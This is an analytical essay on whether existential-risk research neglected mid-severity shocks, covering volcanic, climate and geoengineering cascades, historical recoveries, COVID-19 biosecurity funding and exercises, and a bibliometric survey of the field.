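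Mani and colleagues cite Bostrom and Ćirković's book for their definition of global catastrophe. Under that definition, a loss of $10 trillion would certainly qualify and one of $10 billion certainly would not. The estimated loss in the Rainier scenario falls a little short of $10 trillion, and the Icelandic eruption would not qualify. Neither estimate includes deaths, so neither can be compared with the threshold of 10% of humanity killed.

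When the Cambridge centre announced the paper, Lara Mani called eruptions of this kind "the more probable scenarios". She is surely right about the eruptions, since level 6 eruptions happen once or twice a century and level 7 eruptions perhaps once or twice in a thousand years. But a catastrophe also requires the volcano to be in a vulnerable place and the damage to keep spreading, and the paper gives no probability for either. The Tatun group's last known eruption was about 200,000 years ago, though recent earthquakes suggest it is still active.

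### A collapse that interrupts geoengineering

Before Cremer and Kemp, *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) described more fully how a disaster could halt solar geoengineering. In its scenario, a pandemic, a nuclear war or another catastrophe makes society collapse, so nobody can keep spraying the particles that have kept the planet cool. The particles fall out within a few years, and temperatures rise quickly towards the level they would have reached without them, just after people have lost their institutions and supply chains. Baum (2014), in *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, thought this could lead to extinction.

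Climate models support the physical step in the story, the fast rebound in temperature. The collapse and the survivors' failure to cope are a scenario that Baum and colleagues reasoned through without simulating it. They drew a practical rule from it, which the think tank IEET published in a summary: a society that wants to minimise the risk of global catastrophe should spray only if catastrophe is more likely from climate change alone than from the double catastrophe. We can write this as

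$$P(\text{catastrophe from warming alone}) > P(\text{collapse}) \times P(\text{spraying stops}) \times P(\text{rebound is catastrophic})$$

where each of the last two probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that the left side is 3%, and that the three terms on the right are 10%, 50% and 40%. The right side is then 2%, so spraying is the safer choice. If the collapse were certain to stop the spraying, the right side would be 4% and the answer would reverse.

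That middle term is the most disputed. In 2018 Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued that a pause would do little harm if somebody resumed spraying within a few months, and that several countries could keep spare equipment and would all have a strong reason to use it. Only an enormous or oddly specific disaster would stop the spraying for longer. The double catastrophe is therefore a convincing account of how one global catastrophe could make the next one worse, but it is much less informative about shocks on the scale of a recession or a regional war.

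### Climate change as a contributor

A more gradual cascade could start with a smaller disaster. In 2021 Simon Beard and colleagues, most of them connected with the Cambridge centre, described a "global systems death spiral", in which climate change damages ecosystems, which then produce less food. Food shortages weaken governments and encourage conflict, and governments that are fighting or failing protect ecosystems badly, so the loop begins again.

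They cited published studies for the separate links but did not simulate the loop or estimate its speed. The evidence is stronger for some links than for others. Studies of climate and violence have produced mixed results, and extreme weather seems to affect small local conflicts more than wars between states, which are more dangerous for humanity as a whole. John Halstead objected to the food link when the paper appeared on a forum for effective altruists. He argued that warming of 5°C might cut yields of major crops by up to 20%, but that various studies expected better farming to raise yields by 25% to 150% by 2050. The paper's defenders answered that they were more worried about sudden disruption than about average yields. This is a fair distinction, but they still need evidence about how large such a disruption could be.

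In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) combined climate models with population projections to estimate how many people will live where the average annual temperature exceeds 29°C. About 30 million people live in such places now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf Coast. On a medium-high path for emissions and population, the figure would be about 2 billion by 2070. They laid the hot areas over a 2021 index of state fragility and marked the capitals of nuclear-armed states and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. Many of the hottest places are in countries with fragile governments.

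This calculation measures exposure and does not estimate how many of the 2 billion people would die, move or fight. It also compares projected heat in 2070 with political conditions in 2021, which the paper calls a rough proxy. The paper cites a crop study that comes closer to measuring a shock. In the four leading maize regions, the yearly chance of production losses above 10% would rise from 7% with 2°C of warming to 86% with 4°C. The paper includes a diagram of how such losses might lead to export bans, financial crises and wars, and proposes research into these effects. It suggests reusing models of the 2007–2008 financial crisis to test how a climate shock might spread.

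Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that such outcomes deserve study but called the emissions path behind the maps implausible, because it assumes heavy coal use in 2100 and no climate policy. Under a high-emissions path they consider more plausible, the world warms by 2.1 to 3.5°C by 2100, and damage estimates range from about 2% to 15% of world output. Even on pessimistic assumptions about growth, income per person more than doubles in most countries, and losing 15% of a doubled income would still leave people 70% richer than they are now.

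In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp and colleagues maintained that catastrophic climate risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study. Burgess and colleagues seem right about the emissions path, so the 2 billion figure should be lower. Their figures for economic damage answer the worry about cascades less well. Economists usually derive such figures from how countries have coped with past variations in temperature, and that data doesn't include chains of events that have never happened.

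### What uncertainty can and cannot prove

Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, concludes from the uncertainty about climate change that it should count as a global catastrophic risk until somebody rules it out. Baum counts an event as a serious catastrophic risk if there is a more than trivial probability that its severity exceeds the threshold for a global catastrophe. The less sure we are about the severity, the more widely its possible values spread, and the more of them will usually lie beyond that threshold.

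Suppose our best guess is that a shock would kill 1% of humanity, and we are 95% sure the guess is right to within a factor of ten in either direction. If our uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, there is a 2% chance that the shock would kill more than 10% of humanity. If we are 95% sure only to within a factor of 100, the chance rises to 16%.

The arithmetic is sound, and it is a good reason not to be reassured by ignorance. But the wider curve also gives a 2% chance that everyone dies, only because we are less confident in the guess. A banking crisis could count as a possible extinction event by the same reasoning. Baum acknowledges that the argument does not show how large the risk is.

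Baum also compares climate change with nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Beard and colleagues had said that nuclear winter, unlike climate change, had a clear and credible mechanism. Baum replies that the early case for nuclear winter was weaker than they implied. The first models, in 1983, projected cooling of up to 35°C over land, while later ones projected about 10°C. In his influential article of that year, Carl Sagan based his claim about farming on a private communication with two people.

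Since then researchers have modelled more of the chain. *Extinction of the human species* cites one team that traced the effects of smoke on harvests and estimated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between Russia and the United States more than 5 billion. Another team predicts much less soot and therefore milder effects. If the first team is right, a war between India and Pakistan could kill a quarter of humanity, mostly far from the fighting. This is the best-modelled route from a regional event to a global catastrophe, though a nuclear exchange is more than a moderate shock. Even here, according to Baum, hardly anyone has studied the economic and political effects that would follow the crop failures.

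### Systemic risk and polycrisis

Researchers who study systemic risk try to explain why a small failure in a connected system sometimes becomes a large one. *Extinction of the human species* describes how Arnscheidt and colleagues brought this work into the study of global catastrophe by asking how society amplifies hazards. Their framework adds latent risk, a danger that stays dormant until conditions change. The rebound in temperature, for example, stays dormant as long as the spraying continues. They present the framework as a way of organising research, and it includes no new data or simulations.

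Their account of trade and other connections explains why the same change can make the world both safer and more dangerous. Imagine ten countries that each have an independent 10% chance of a food shortage in any year. The chance that all ten have a shortage in the same year is 1 in 10 billion. Suppose they then specialise and trade so well that a bad harvest in one country no longer causes a shortage, but all of them depend on a single shipping network with a 1% chance of failing each year. Each country's risk has fallen from 10% to 1%, but the chance that all ten have a shortage in the same year has risen to 1 in 100.

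Real networks have more than one route, so the example is exaggerated, but it shows why a long period with few local crises is weak evidence that a global one is unlikely. Arnscheidt and colleagues cite trends, such as growing trade in food and reliance on a few staple crops, as evidence that the world as a whole has moved in this direction, but they don't measure a rise in the chance of global failure.

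"Polycrisis" is a popular word for several crises that make one another worse. In 2024, Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues defined it more exactly by separating the slow stresses that weaken a system from the fast triggers that push it into crisis. A crisis in one system can then act as a stress or a trigger in another. Like the framework for systemic risk, this is a vocabulary for describing causes. Researchers can use it to decide what to look for, but it does not predict how often separate crises will combine.

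The rise in food prices before 2008 is an example of a link that has been measured. The initial stress was low grain stocks, and as prices rose, several governments banned or limited exports to protect their own people. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson later estimated that such policies caused about 45% of the increase in the world price of rice between 2006 and 2008. The price began to fall in May 2008, around the time Japan offered to sell rice from its reserves. The frameworks cover the price rise in detail, but to estimate risk we would also need to know how often someone has reserves to sell.

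### Recovery from large disasters

History contains several shocks far larger than a rice crisis. Estimates of the deaths vary widely, especially for the Black Death:

| Disaster | Deaths | Share of people killed | What happened to the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1347–1351 | Perhaps 25 to 50 million in Europe | 30% to 60% of Europeans | Europe took some 150 to 200 years to regain its earlier numbers |
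| First World War | About 15 to 20 million | About 1% of the world | World population was higher within a few years |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | Perhaps 50 million | 1% to 5% of the world | World population rose from about 1.8 billion in 1918 to 2 billion by the late 1920s |
| Second World War | 70 to 85 million | 3% to 4% of the world | World population rose from about 2.3 billion in 1939 to 2.5 billion in 1950 |

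The worst-hit countries took longer to regain their earlier populations than the world as a whole. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly one in seven, and regained its earlier population in the mid-1950s. Within India's present borders, the census counted slightly fewer people in 1921 than in 1911, largely because of influenza. By 1931, the count had risen 11%.

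England's recovery from the Black Death was far slower. Stephen Broadberry and other economic historians estimate that its population fell from about 4.8 million in 1348 to 2.6 million in 1351. Plague kept returning, and by 1450 the population was only about 1.9 million. It did not regain its pre-plague level until the first half of the seventeenth century. Yet the survivors kept their towns, courts and universities, and wages rose because labourers were scarce. After a century of decline, someone in 1450 could easily have believed that it was permanent.

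These cases are strong evidence that losing 3% of the world's people, or even half of a continent's, need not end civilisation. But they include only disasters from which people recovered. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Conquest and forced labour accompanied the diseases, and the Aztec and Inca states never returned. Humanity survived partly because most people lived elsewhere. A shock that struck every continent at once would leave no unaffected region to send help, or to carry on if the others failed.

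Even a record of recovery from every past shock would not rule out a small risk of permanent collapse, as the invented example of common and rare shocks showed. The record is also unavoidably biased, because nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone.

It is hard to know whether people today would recover better or worse. In 1348 most Europeans worked on the land and could grow food without imported fuel, fertiliser or spare parts. Today most people live in towns, and the astronomer Martin Rees has warned that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if power and food supplies failed. But modern societies also have vaccines, weather forecasts and ships that can bring grain from the other side of the world. They can also get help from richer countries, as Western Europe did when the United States sent it about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan from 1948. Medieval Europe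 had no such donor. A connected world probably recovers faster than a less connected one if a disaster spares some rich countries, but more slowly if all of them are hit.

Population figures also don't measure the kind of harm that matters most to Ord's argument. By 1950 the world had more people than before the Second World War, but it also had the nuclear weapons that the war had produced.

### From catastrophe to extinction

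History and models provide little evidence about human extinction itself. *Extinction of the human species* calls it "a very high bar", even for several threats in combination, because a disaster would have to reach nearly everyone, across very different places, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. Some of the great extinctions of other species probably did involve several stresses. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck a world that huge volcanic eruptions in India may already have weakened. This is a precedent for combined shocks, but the asteroid was ten kilometres wide, and some of the stresses in such extinctions unfolded over thousands of years.

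*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a useful way to check claims about cascades, which applies equally well to volcanoes. It divides a path to catastrophe into steps: a harmful process begins, it has serious effects, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers on a vast scale, and the survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Each step needs its own evidence, because proof of one "does not automatically support the entire pathway".

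For an eruption of Mount Rainier, there is good evidence that ash would close airports and ports, and an economic model estimates what that might cost the world. No study in this literature shows that losing 2% of five years' output would bring down governments worldwide, or that people could not then rebuild. The heat maps in *Climate Endgame* likewise support an early step. The famine models for nuclear war reach about the fifth step, and even with 5 billion dead, some 3 billion people would still be alive.

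The last step is to ask whether the damage is permanent. According to *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, a single chain of events with a permanent result can qualify as an existential catastrophe, but many independent small disasters do not add up to one. A long disruption does not prove that recovery is impossible, as England's three centuries show. In Sienicki and Sienicki's account, survivors can recover without rebuilding the same institutions, as long as they keep or regain the capacity for a viable future.

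Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest some reasons why survivors of a global collapse might fail to recover. One is the lack of easily extracted coal and oil, which Bostrom had already mentioned in 2002. Another is that people might live in groups too small and scattered to cooperate, and these could die out one by one. These concerns are reasonable, but Arnscheidt and colleagues call any reasoning about life after a global collapse speculative. Survivors would also inherit books, dams and vast amounts of refined metal, which nobody had before the first industrial revolution, and it is unclear how much these would make up for the missing coal.

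## COVID-19 as a test case

COVID-19 tests the charge more directly than medieval plague or the price of rice does. Humanity survived it, existential-risk research was already an established field when it began, and some people in the field had been working on pandemics for years. If caring mainly about extinction led them to set ordinary disasters aside, what they wrote and funded before 2020 should show signs of it.

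### The toll and the thresholds

WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that about 22.1 million more people died from 2020 to 2023 than expected from past trends. Governments had reported only 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19. The larger figure also includes deaths that nobody traced to the virus and deaths from other causes where health care broke down. An earlier estimate, WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), covered only the first two years. The new total is a little below Ord's figure of more than 25 million and equals just under 0.3% of humanity.

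World output fell by about 3% in 2020. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected losses to reach $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024, relative to its pre-pandemic forecasts. The pandemic was therefore a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's standard, whether measured by deaths or by economic losses.

Specialists in biological risk had mostly used a higher threshold for a global catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) loosely defined one as 100 million deaths. Crystal Watson of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American think tank that studies epidemics and biological weapons, used the 1918 influenza pandemic as the minimum in a talk to effective altruists, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Watson, 2018). In the spring of 2020, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) mentioned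 an even stricter standard, the death of a quarter of humanity.

| Standard | Deaths required | COVID-19's toll as a share of that |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million | 221% |
| Watson | 50 to 100 million, her range for the 1918 pandemic | 22% to 44% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 100 million | 22% |
| 10% of humanity | About 800 million | 3% |
| Strict standard mentioned by GCRI | About 2 billion | 1% |

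GCRI's staff thought COVID-19 would probably never meet the stricter standards but still deserved their attention, both as an emergency and as a chance to prepare for something worse.

### A definition without a death toll

In 2017 the Johns Hopkins centre proposed a definition of "global catastrophic biological risk", now the field's term for the worst pandemics and biological attacks. The definition, quoted in *For the Good of the Globe*, describes events that lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" beyond the combined control of governments and the private sector. It also mentions lasting damage to governments, economies, international relations or security. GCRI thought both the 1918 pandemic and COVID-19 could qualify.

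Taken literally, the definition did not exclude a pandemic like COVID-19, because it gave no minimum number of deaths and covered natural outbreaks as well as attacks and accidents. In practice, people at the centre often had something worse in mind. Watson's minimum was at least twice COVID-19's eventual toll. A Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security report on how to communicate these risks (2019) described them as developments that could harm the whole species or radically change the course of civilisation.

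Other specialists saw that the boundary was unclear. In *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Palmer, Tiu and colleagues pointed out that some scholars considered epidemics the only global catastrophes in history, while others thought no past epidemic qualified. Beth Cameron of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, responded to the new definition by warning that the world was "largely unprepared" for a fast-spreading and highly lethal outbreak, NTI reported. Her warning would have applied to many outbreaks that fell short of the definition. Such a vague threshold could have drawn attention away from ordinary pandemics only if people used it to decide what to work on. Their calculations and grants are better evidence of whether they did than the definition's wording.

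### A gap in the cost-effectiveness table

Millett and Snyder-Beattie made the most explicit case for putting extinction first in biosecurity. They estimated what it would cost to save a year of life by reducing biological threats of different sizes. Their formula was

$$\text{cost per life-year} = \frac{C}{N \times L \times R}$$

where *C* is the money spent, *N* the number of events expected in a century, *L* the life-years lost in each, and *R* the share of the risk that the money removes. They set *C* at $250 billion, their estimate of the cost of bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum standards for a century. They assumed that this would cut ordinary biological threats by 20% and the risk of extinction by only 1%, since anyone who designed a disease to kill everyone would try to defeat medical defences.

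The fourth row of this table is not theirs. It applies their formula to one pandemic per century with COVID-19's death toll.

| Size of event | Deaths per event | Events per century | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 1 to 10 | 100 | $25 million to $250 million |
| Event | 100 to 1,000 | 10 | $2.5 million to $25 million |
| Disaster | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 | $250,000 to $2.5 million |
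| Pandemic like COVID-19 | 22.1 million | 1 | About $1,100 |
| Extinction | Everyone, and all future generations | Far below 1 | $0.13 to $1,600 |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie concluded that reducing the risk of extinction was at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity, but the largest event in their comparison kills 100,000 people. Reducing the risk of a pandemic like COVID-19 would have compared much better, with a cost per year of life saved within the range for reducing extinction risk. Their formula assumes that each death takes away 50 years of life, which is too many for a disease that mostly killed older people. With 10 years per death, the cost rises to about $5,700, still far below the $100,000 that they considered reasonable for health care in rich countries.

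They also repeated the calculation for policymakers who give little weight to distant generations. In their two more cautious models, reducing extinction risk then cost between $110,000 and $16 million per life-year saved. Discounting would change the pandemic estimate much less, because most of the benefit goes to people already alive. For these policymakers, the ordinary pandemic would probably have been the better target.

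The missing middle row is a real weakness, but a severity threshold does not fully explain it. The paper was about deliberate attacks, and no biological attack has ever killed millions, so there was no historical record on which to base such a row. The proposed spending matters more than the ranking. The $250 billion would have gone to detecting outbreaks and treating patients, capacities the world lacked in 2020. By 2014, only a third of countries had reported meeting the International Health Regulations, the global rules on preparing for outbreaks. The paper cites a World Bank estimate that meeting minimum standards would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics.

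Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrote that nobody should abandon ordinary health work for the sake of future people, but they wanted more money for measures that are especially useful in the worst case, such as plans for turning a large part of the economy over to fighting a disease. They suggested an experiment in which people would be paid to avoid catching influenza for a year while they kept essential services running, and governments would have found the results useful in March 2020.

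### What the grants paid for

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the main donor with an interest in extinction. Its *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains why it gave the centre $16 million over three years, Open Philanthropy's largest biosecurity grant up to then. The centre planned to spend about a third of its money and staff time on global catastrophes and the rest on general public health preparedness. Open Philanthropy thought this reasonable because many of the systems that prevent a catastrophe, such as disease surveillance and the distribution of medicine, also manage smaller outbreaks.

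The grant was to raise the centre's yearly budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million. Two-thirds of the new budget would go to general preparedness, about as much as the centre had previously spent on everything. In this case at least, money from a donor worried about catastrophes did not displace work on ordinary pandemics. Open Philanthropy did note that it would have liked the centre to give catastrophes a higher priority, and it planned to offer regular advice on which projects to choose. The threshold might have had more influence if the centre had been newer or more dependent on one donor.

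Good Ventures' *CHS* (2019) records another $19.5 million in support over three years, awarded in September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan reported the first cases. Open Philanthropy had also called natural pandemics "one of the biggest current risks to global welfare", according to Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat That Could Kill 30 Million People*.

The clearest sign of a threshold comes from Claire Zabel, who worked on Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants. In *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, Zabel (2018) told effective altruists that her team's biosecurity work aimed to protect the long-term future, while the organisation's health and policy programmes did more to help people now. She suggested looking for measures that are useful only in a terrible emergency, since people who deal with everyday disease have little reason to develop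 them. She also reported that some biosecurity experts worried about money going to speculative dangers while people were suffering from real ones, a concern she thought very reasonable.

One would expect this advice from someone who sets priorities by severity. Yet her examples, antiviral drugs and vaccines that scientists could develop very quickly, were both valuable against COVID-19. Her colleagues had looked for hard scientific obstacles to fast vaccines and found few. The advice would have done more harm if the emergency had required something like a stockpile of masks, which are also useful in milder outbreaks.

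*How well-funded is biosecurity philanthropy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a company tracing engineered pathogens might look only for donors interested in catastrophes and miss the much larger sums available for work on drug-resistant infections, even though many of the methods are the same.

Few effective altruists worked on any of this. Zabel (2017), in *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area*, said that they had known about the subject for a while but hadn't studied it as deeply as they had AI. An interest in extinction may well have contributed to that, since participants in a 2008 survey at Oxford gave a natural pandemic only a 0.05% chance of causing extinction by 2100, compared with 2% for an engineered pandemic.

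### Two pandemic exercises

The Johns Hopkins centre used Open Philanthropy's money to run two exercises in which former officials and business leaders acted out their response to an invented pandemic.

The first, Clade X, took place in Washington on 15 May 2018 before nearly 150 invited guests and was livestreamed to the public, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In the scenario, a group releases an engineered virus that kills 150 million people, well above every threshold based on the 1918 pandemic. But the center's *Clade X policy recommendations* (2018) begin with ordinary capacities: making new vaccines within months, strengthening the global health system, and building a national public health system that can manage a pandemic. Eric Toner, who designed the exercise, told Business Insider that even devoted and experienced officials struggled to deal with something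 like this.

The second exercise, Event 201, came much closer to what happened. The centre ran it on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. RallyPoint's *The Event 201 scenario* reproduces the outline, in which 65 million people die within 18 months. That is about three times COVID-19's toll over four years, but below Millett and Snyder-Beattie's threshold. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* describes the exercise as the first in the centre's series to focus on the economic threat. In a call to action published on 17 January 2020, the organisers warned that a severe pandemic could set off "major cascading economic and societal consequences" (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2020). Critics accused the field of ignoring this kind of spreading damage, but the field's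 largest donor paid for the exercise.

The timing makes Event 201 look more prophetic than it was. The centre said in January 2020 that the exercise had not been a prediction. People who warn of a pandemic every year or two will have a recent warning to point to when a pandemic arrives, so a fair count of their warnings would include those from years when no pandemic followed.

The centre's earlier exercises help to show what influenced its choice of scenarios. Dark Winter in 2001 and Atlantic Storm in 2005 both featured terrorists spreading smallpox, so the centre was concentrating on deliberate attacks more than a decade before Open Philanthropy's grant, when the American government was preoccupied with bioterrorism. Its scenarios turned to a natural outbreak and economic damage after it received money from a donor concerned about extinction, though the two co-hosts may have influenced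 that change more than the donor did.

### The Global Health Security Index

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Johns Hopkins centre published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index in October 2019, days after Event 201. The index scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. NTI acknowledged Open Philanthropy's support for the index. NTI's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* presented it as a set of benchmarks for national preparedness, including for the most extreme events, and the GHS Index website links its indicators to the 2017 definition.

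The index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both then suffered heavily. New Zealand, ranked 35th, kept deaths very low for two years. Countries had also received credit in the index for not restricting travel, in line with international health rules at the time, but early border closures later helped several countries keep the virus out.

Jorge Ledesma, Jennifer Nuzzo and colleagues defended the index in 2023. After correcting the death figures for under-reporting and for the age of each population, they found that countries with higher scores did tend to have lower excess mortality, though the United States was a conspicuous exception. Nuzzo had helped to lead the index, so she had an interest in the result, but the corrections are reasonable.

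Whichever analysis is right, a severity threshold was not the problem, because the index measured laboratories, surveillance and emergency plans, which all matter in ordinary outbreaks. It was much worse at measuring whether leaders would use these resources or whether people would trust the advice they received.

### How the field judged its own record

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *2019 Annual Report* (2020), which its directors finished at the end of 2020, says that earlier work had prepared the centre to react quickly, and thanks Open Philanthropy for making the work possible. An organisation's report to its supporters is weak evidence of success, but Cambridge researchers, who had no reason to flatter the centre, were relying on its updates in the spring of 2020. However, in late February at least one of the centre's experts advised the general public not to wear masks,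 as did the World Health Organization and American health agencies.

The general existential-risk institutes were less prepared. GCRI's staff wrote, "We are not experts on pandemics." CSER (2020), the Cambridge centre, said COVID-19 was smaller than the risks it had been set up to study, but treated the pandemic as a case study in how people respond to global dangers. Its researchers also helped to compile a useful list of 275 options for reducing transmission, but they began this work after the pandemic had started.

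Ord's book went to press before the outbreak and came out in March 2020. Bayesian Investor's review, *The Precipice* (2020), observed that the book dealt with pandemics, but not with ones as survivable as COVID-19. Ord told Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) that experts had predicted such an event, and that societies stop paying for their defences once the last disaster has faded from memory. He later admitted that he had misjudged the World Health Organization and the American Centers for Disease Control, which he had held in very high regard and thought had failed to live up to it. His misjudgement supports critics who say the field studied hazards and neglected vulnerabilities, although most people outside the field had trusted the same agencies.

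Some effective altruists were harsher. *Why did EA organizations fail at fighting to prevent the COVID-19 pandemic?* accuses the movement's organisations of being "asleep" in 2017, when the United States lifted a moratorium on funding certain experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous. The post assumes that the virus escaped from a laboratory, which remains disputed. Commenters replied that many people in the field had worried about such research and tried to prevent it, and that the deaths of some patients don't show that doctors are useless. If the virus did come from a laboratory, the failure would count against the field's competence but hardly against its focus on extinction, since that focus gave people especially strong reason to study accidents with dangerous pathogens.

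*Which non-EA-funded organisations did well on Covid?* points to the New England Complex Systems Institute as a group outside the movement that did well. Its president, Yaneer Bar-Yam, called for limits on international travel in January 2020. He had reached that view with Taleb and another colleague by thinking about extreme outcomes. They argued that when a danger can multiply, people should act before knowing how bad it is. Attention to the worst case gave them a reason to take an ordinary pandemic seriously sooner.

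### What changed after 2020

Most specialists kept their priorities and used COVID-19 to argue for them. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, called the world "woefully unprepared" and the pandemic a warning shot, in an article about stopping states from developing biological weapons. *For the Good of the Globe* puts COVID-19's impact well below that of possible future catastrophes, and *No Place to Hide* describes natural pandemics that could be far worse. These comparisons are fair, but they treat the pandemic mainly as a small example of a larger threat.

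A few researchers paid more attention to how the damage had spread. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2020) used the pandemic to test and refine their account of hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures, and asked what it revealed about fragile institutions. Ord's recommendations also shifted towards defences that work against many diseases, such as cleaner indoor air and genetic sequencing that can detect an unfamiliar virus. He saw it as an advantage that these defences would also reduce colds and influenza.

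Donors and governments responded less than people in the field had hoped. SoGive, a charity adviser that surveyed organisations working on extreme biological risks, had predicted that many more donors would enter the field and that governments would raise their spending, though not by enough. Ord thought spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins centre a three-year grant of $10 million in 2023, about half the size of its 2019 grant.

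It is unclear whether the pandemic raised or lowered existential risk. Nobody in this literature has estimated the net effect, although COVID-19 is the best-documented mid-severity shock in history. Scientists showed they could produce several vaccines within a year, which should make later pandemics easier to survive. But countries cooperated for only a few months before political divisions returned, and the dispute over the virus's origin added to the mistrust between China and the United States. Some of this may have revealed old weaknesses without creating new ones, a distinction Greaves draws.

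### Health agencies as a comparison

If the focus on extinction caused the field's failings, organisations without that focus should have been better prepared, but many were not. The American government planned to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, about 1,600 times the Johns Hopkins centre's enlarged budget, and still struggled to provide working tests in February 2020.

Before COVID-19, British officials planned for an influenza pandemic that might kill hundreds of thousands of people in the country. For other new infectious diseases, the government's 2017 risk register suggested up to 100 deaths. The public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The officials' mistake was to expect the next pandemic to resemble the ones they knew. They had no interest in human extinction and were willing to plan for a disaster that people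 would survive.

Recent experience seems to explain more. Taiwan and South Korea had outbreaks of related diseases in 2003 and 2015 respectively. Both improved their systems afterwards and responded quickly in 2020. This fits Ord's point about fading memories, which would affect a health ministry and a philosophy institute in much the same way.

Health agencies had to run hospitals and persuade the public, while researchers only had to think and write, so their similar results may have had different causes. A focus on extinction may still have narrowed some researchers' interests, as Zabel's advice and the gap in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's table suggest. But the pandemic makes it hard to argue that this focus was the main reason anyone was unprepared.

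COVID-19 was also an unusually easy test for the field. Defending against a disease that might kill everyone requires many of the same laboratories, vaccines and hospitals as defending against one that kills 0.3% of humanity, so donors who cared only about the first still paid for defences against the second. They had no similar reason to fund work on banking crises, which have no extinction-level version.

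## What the field published and funded

If existential-risk researchers neglected banking crises, conventional wars and other survivable shocks, their publications and grants should show it. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough count of the publications. It found 3,437 documents that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, as of July 2024.

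They grouped these documents by their reference lists. Two documents counted as similar if they cited many of the same works, and shared references that few others cited counted for more. About half of the documents had too little in common with the rest to join the network. The researchers then removed groups that used "existential risk" in an unrelated sense, such as the danger an illness poses to one patient. This left 1,105 documents.

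These documents fall into ten clusters: the field's founding texts, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and new biotechnology. Output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI usually makes up around a quarter of each year's total, and climate change is a close second.

No cluster is about recessions, financial crises or conventional war, which fits the critics' complaint. However, papers are grouped by whether they cite the same works, not by the severity of the events they discuss. The AI cluster, for example, includes papers on the everyday harms of current systems as well as on extinction. We therefore can't add up clusters to find what share of the field's work concerned survivable shocks.

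### Work on cascades

The risk-management cluster comes closest to the critics' subject. Jehn and colleagues mention Mignan and Wang's work on how catastrophic hazards interact, which identified network failures and business interruptions as key factors in cascades. Cevik and Jalles found that countries more vulnerable to climate change were more likely to default on their debts. Other papers covered how COVID-19 affected food supply chains and transport. But several of these papers are not mainly about global catastrophe, and the people who studied survivable shocks in detail often came from outside the field.

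The links between this work and the literature on extinction appear fairly weak. The founding texts share the most references with the AI and climate clusters. Of the smaller clusters, only food security overlaps most with the founding texts. The field has no journal of its own. *Futures* publishes many of the foundational papers and *AI & Society* many of those on AI, so researchers in different clusters may rarely see each other's work. Jehn and colleagues recommend closer ties with research on systemic risk. Arnscheidt and colleagues' framework for joining the two subjects came out in a journal in 2025, too late for the search.

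Several of the critics' own papers were among the unconnected documents, including *Democratising Risk*, Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulative AI risk, and the paper by Liu, Lauta and Maas on COVID-19. The rest of the field may have ignored them, but a document also drops out of the network if OpenAlex has a faulty reference list for it. Joseph Carlsmith's well-known report on existential risk from AI dropped out too, though it is not a dissident work.

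The 2020 figures are also easy to overinterpret. The field's total output dipped that year while the number of papers on pandemics rose, and Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers may have put aside other risks to work on COVID-19. If so, they responded quickly to a survivable shock. However, most papers in the pandemic cluster use "existential risk" loosely, to mean any grave danger, and many of their authors probably came from public health and had never worked on extinction.

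### Missing subjects

Some of the gaps concern dangers that could kill a large part of humanity. Jehn and colleagues found no separate cluster on nuclear war, little on ecosystem collapse or asteroids, and no document that explicitly examined great-power conflict as a global catastrophic risk. Severity alone can't explain what the field covered, because researchers who simply chose the most lethal hazards would not have neglected nuclear war.

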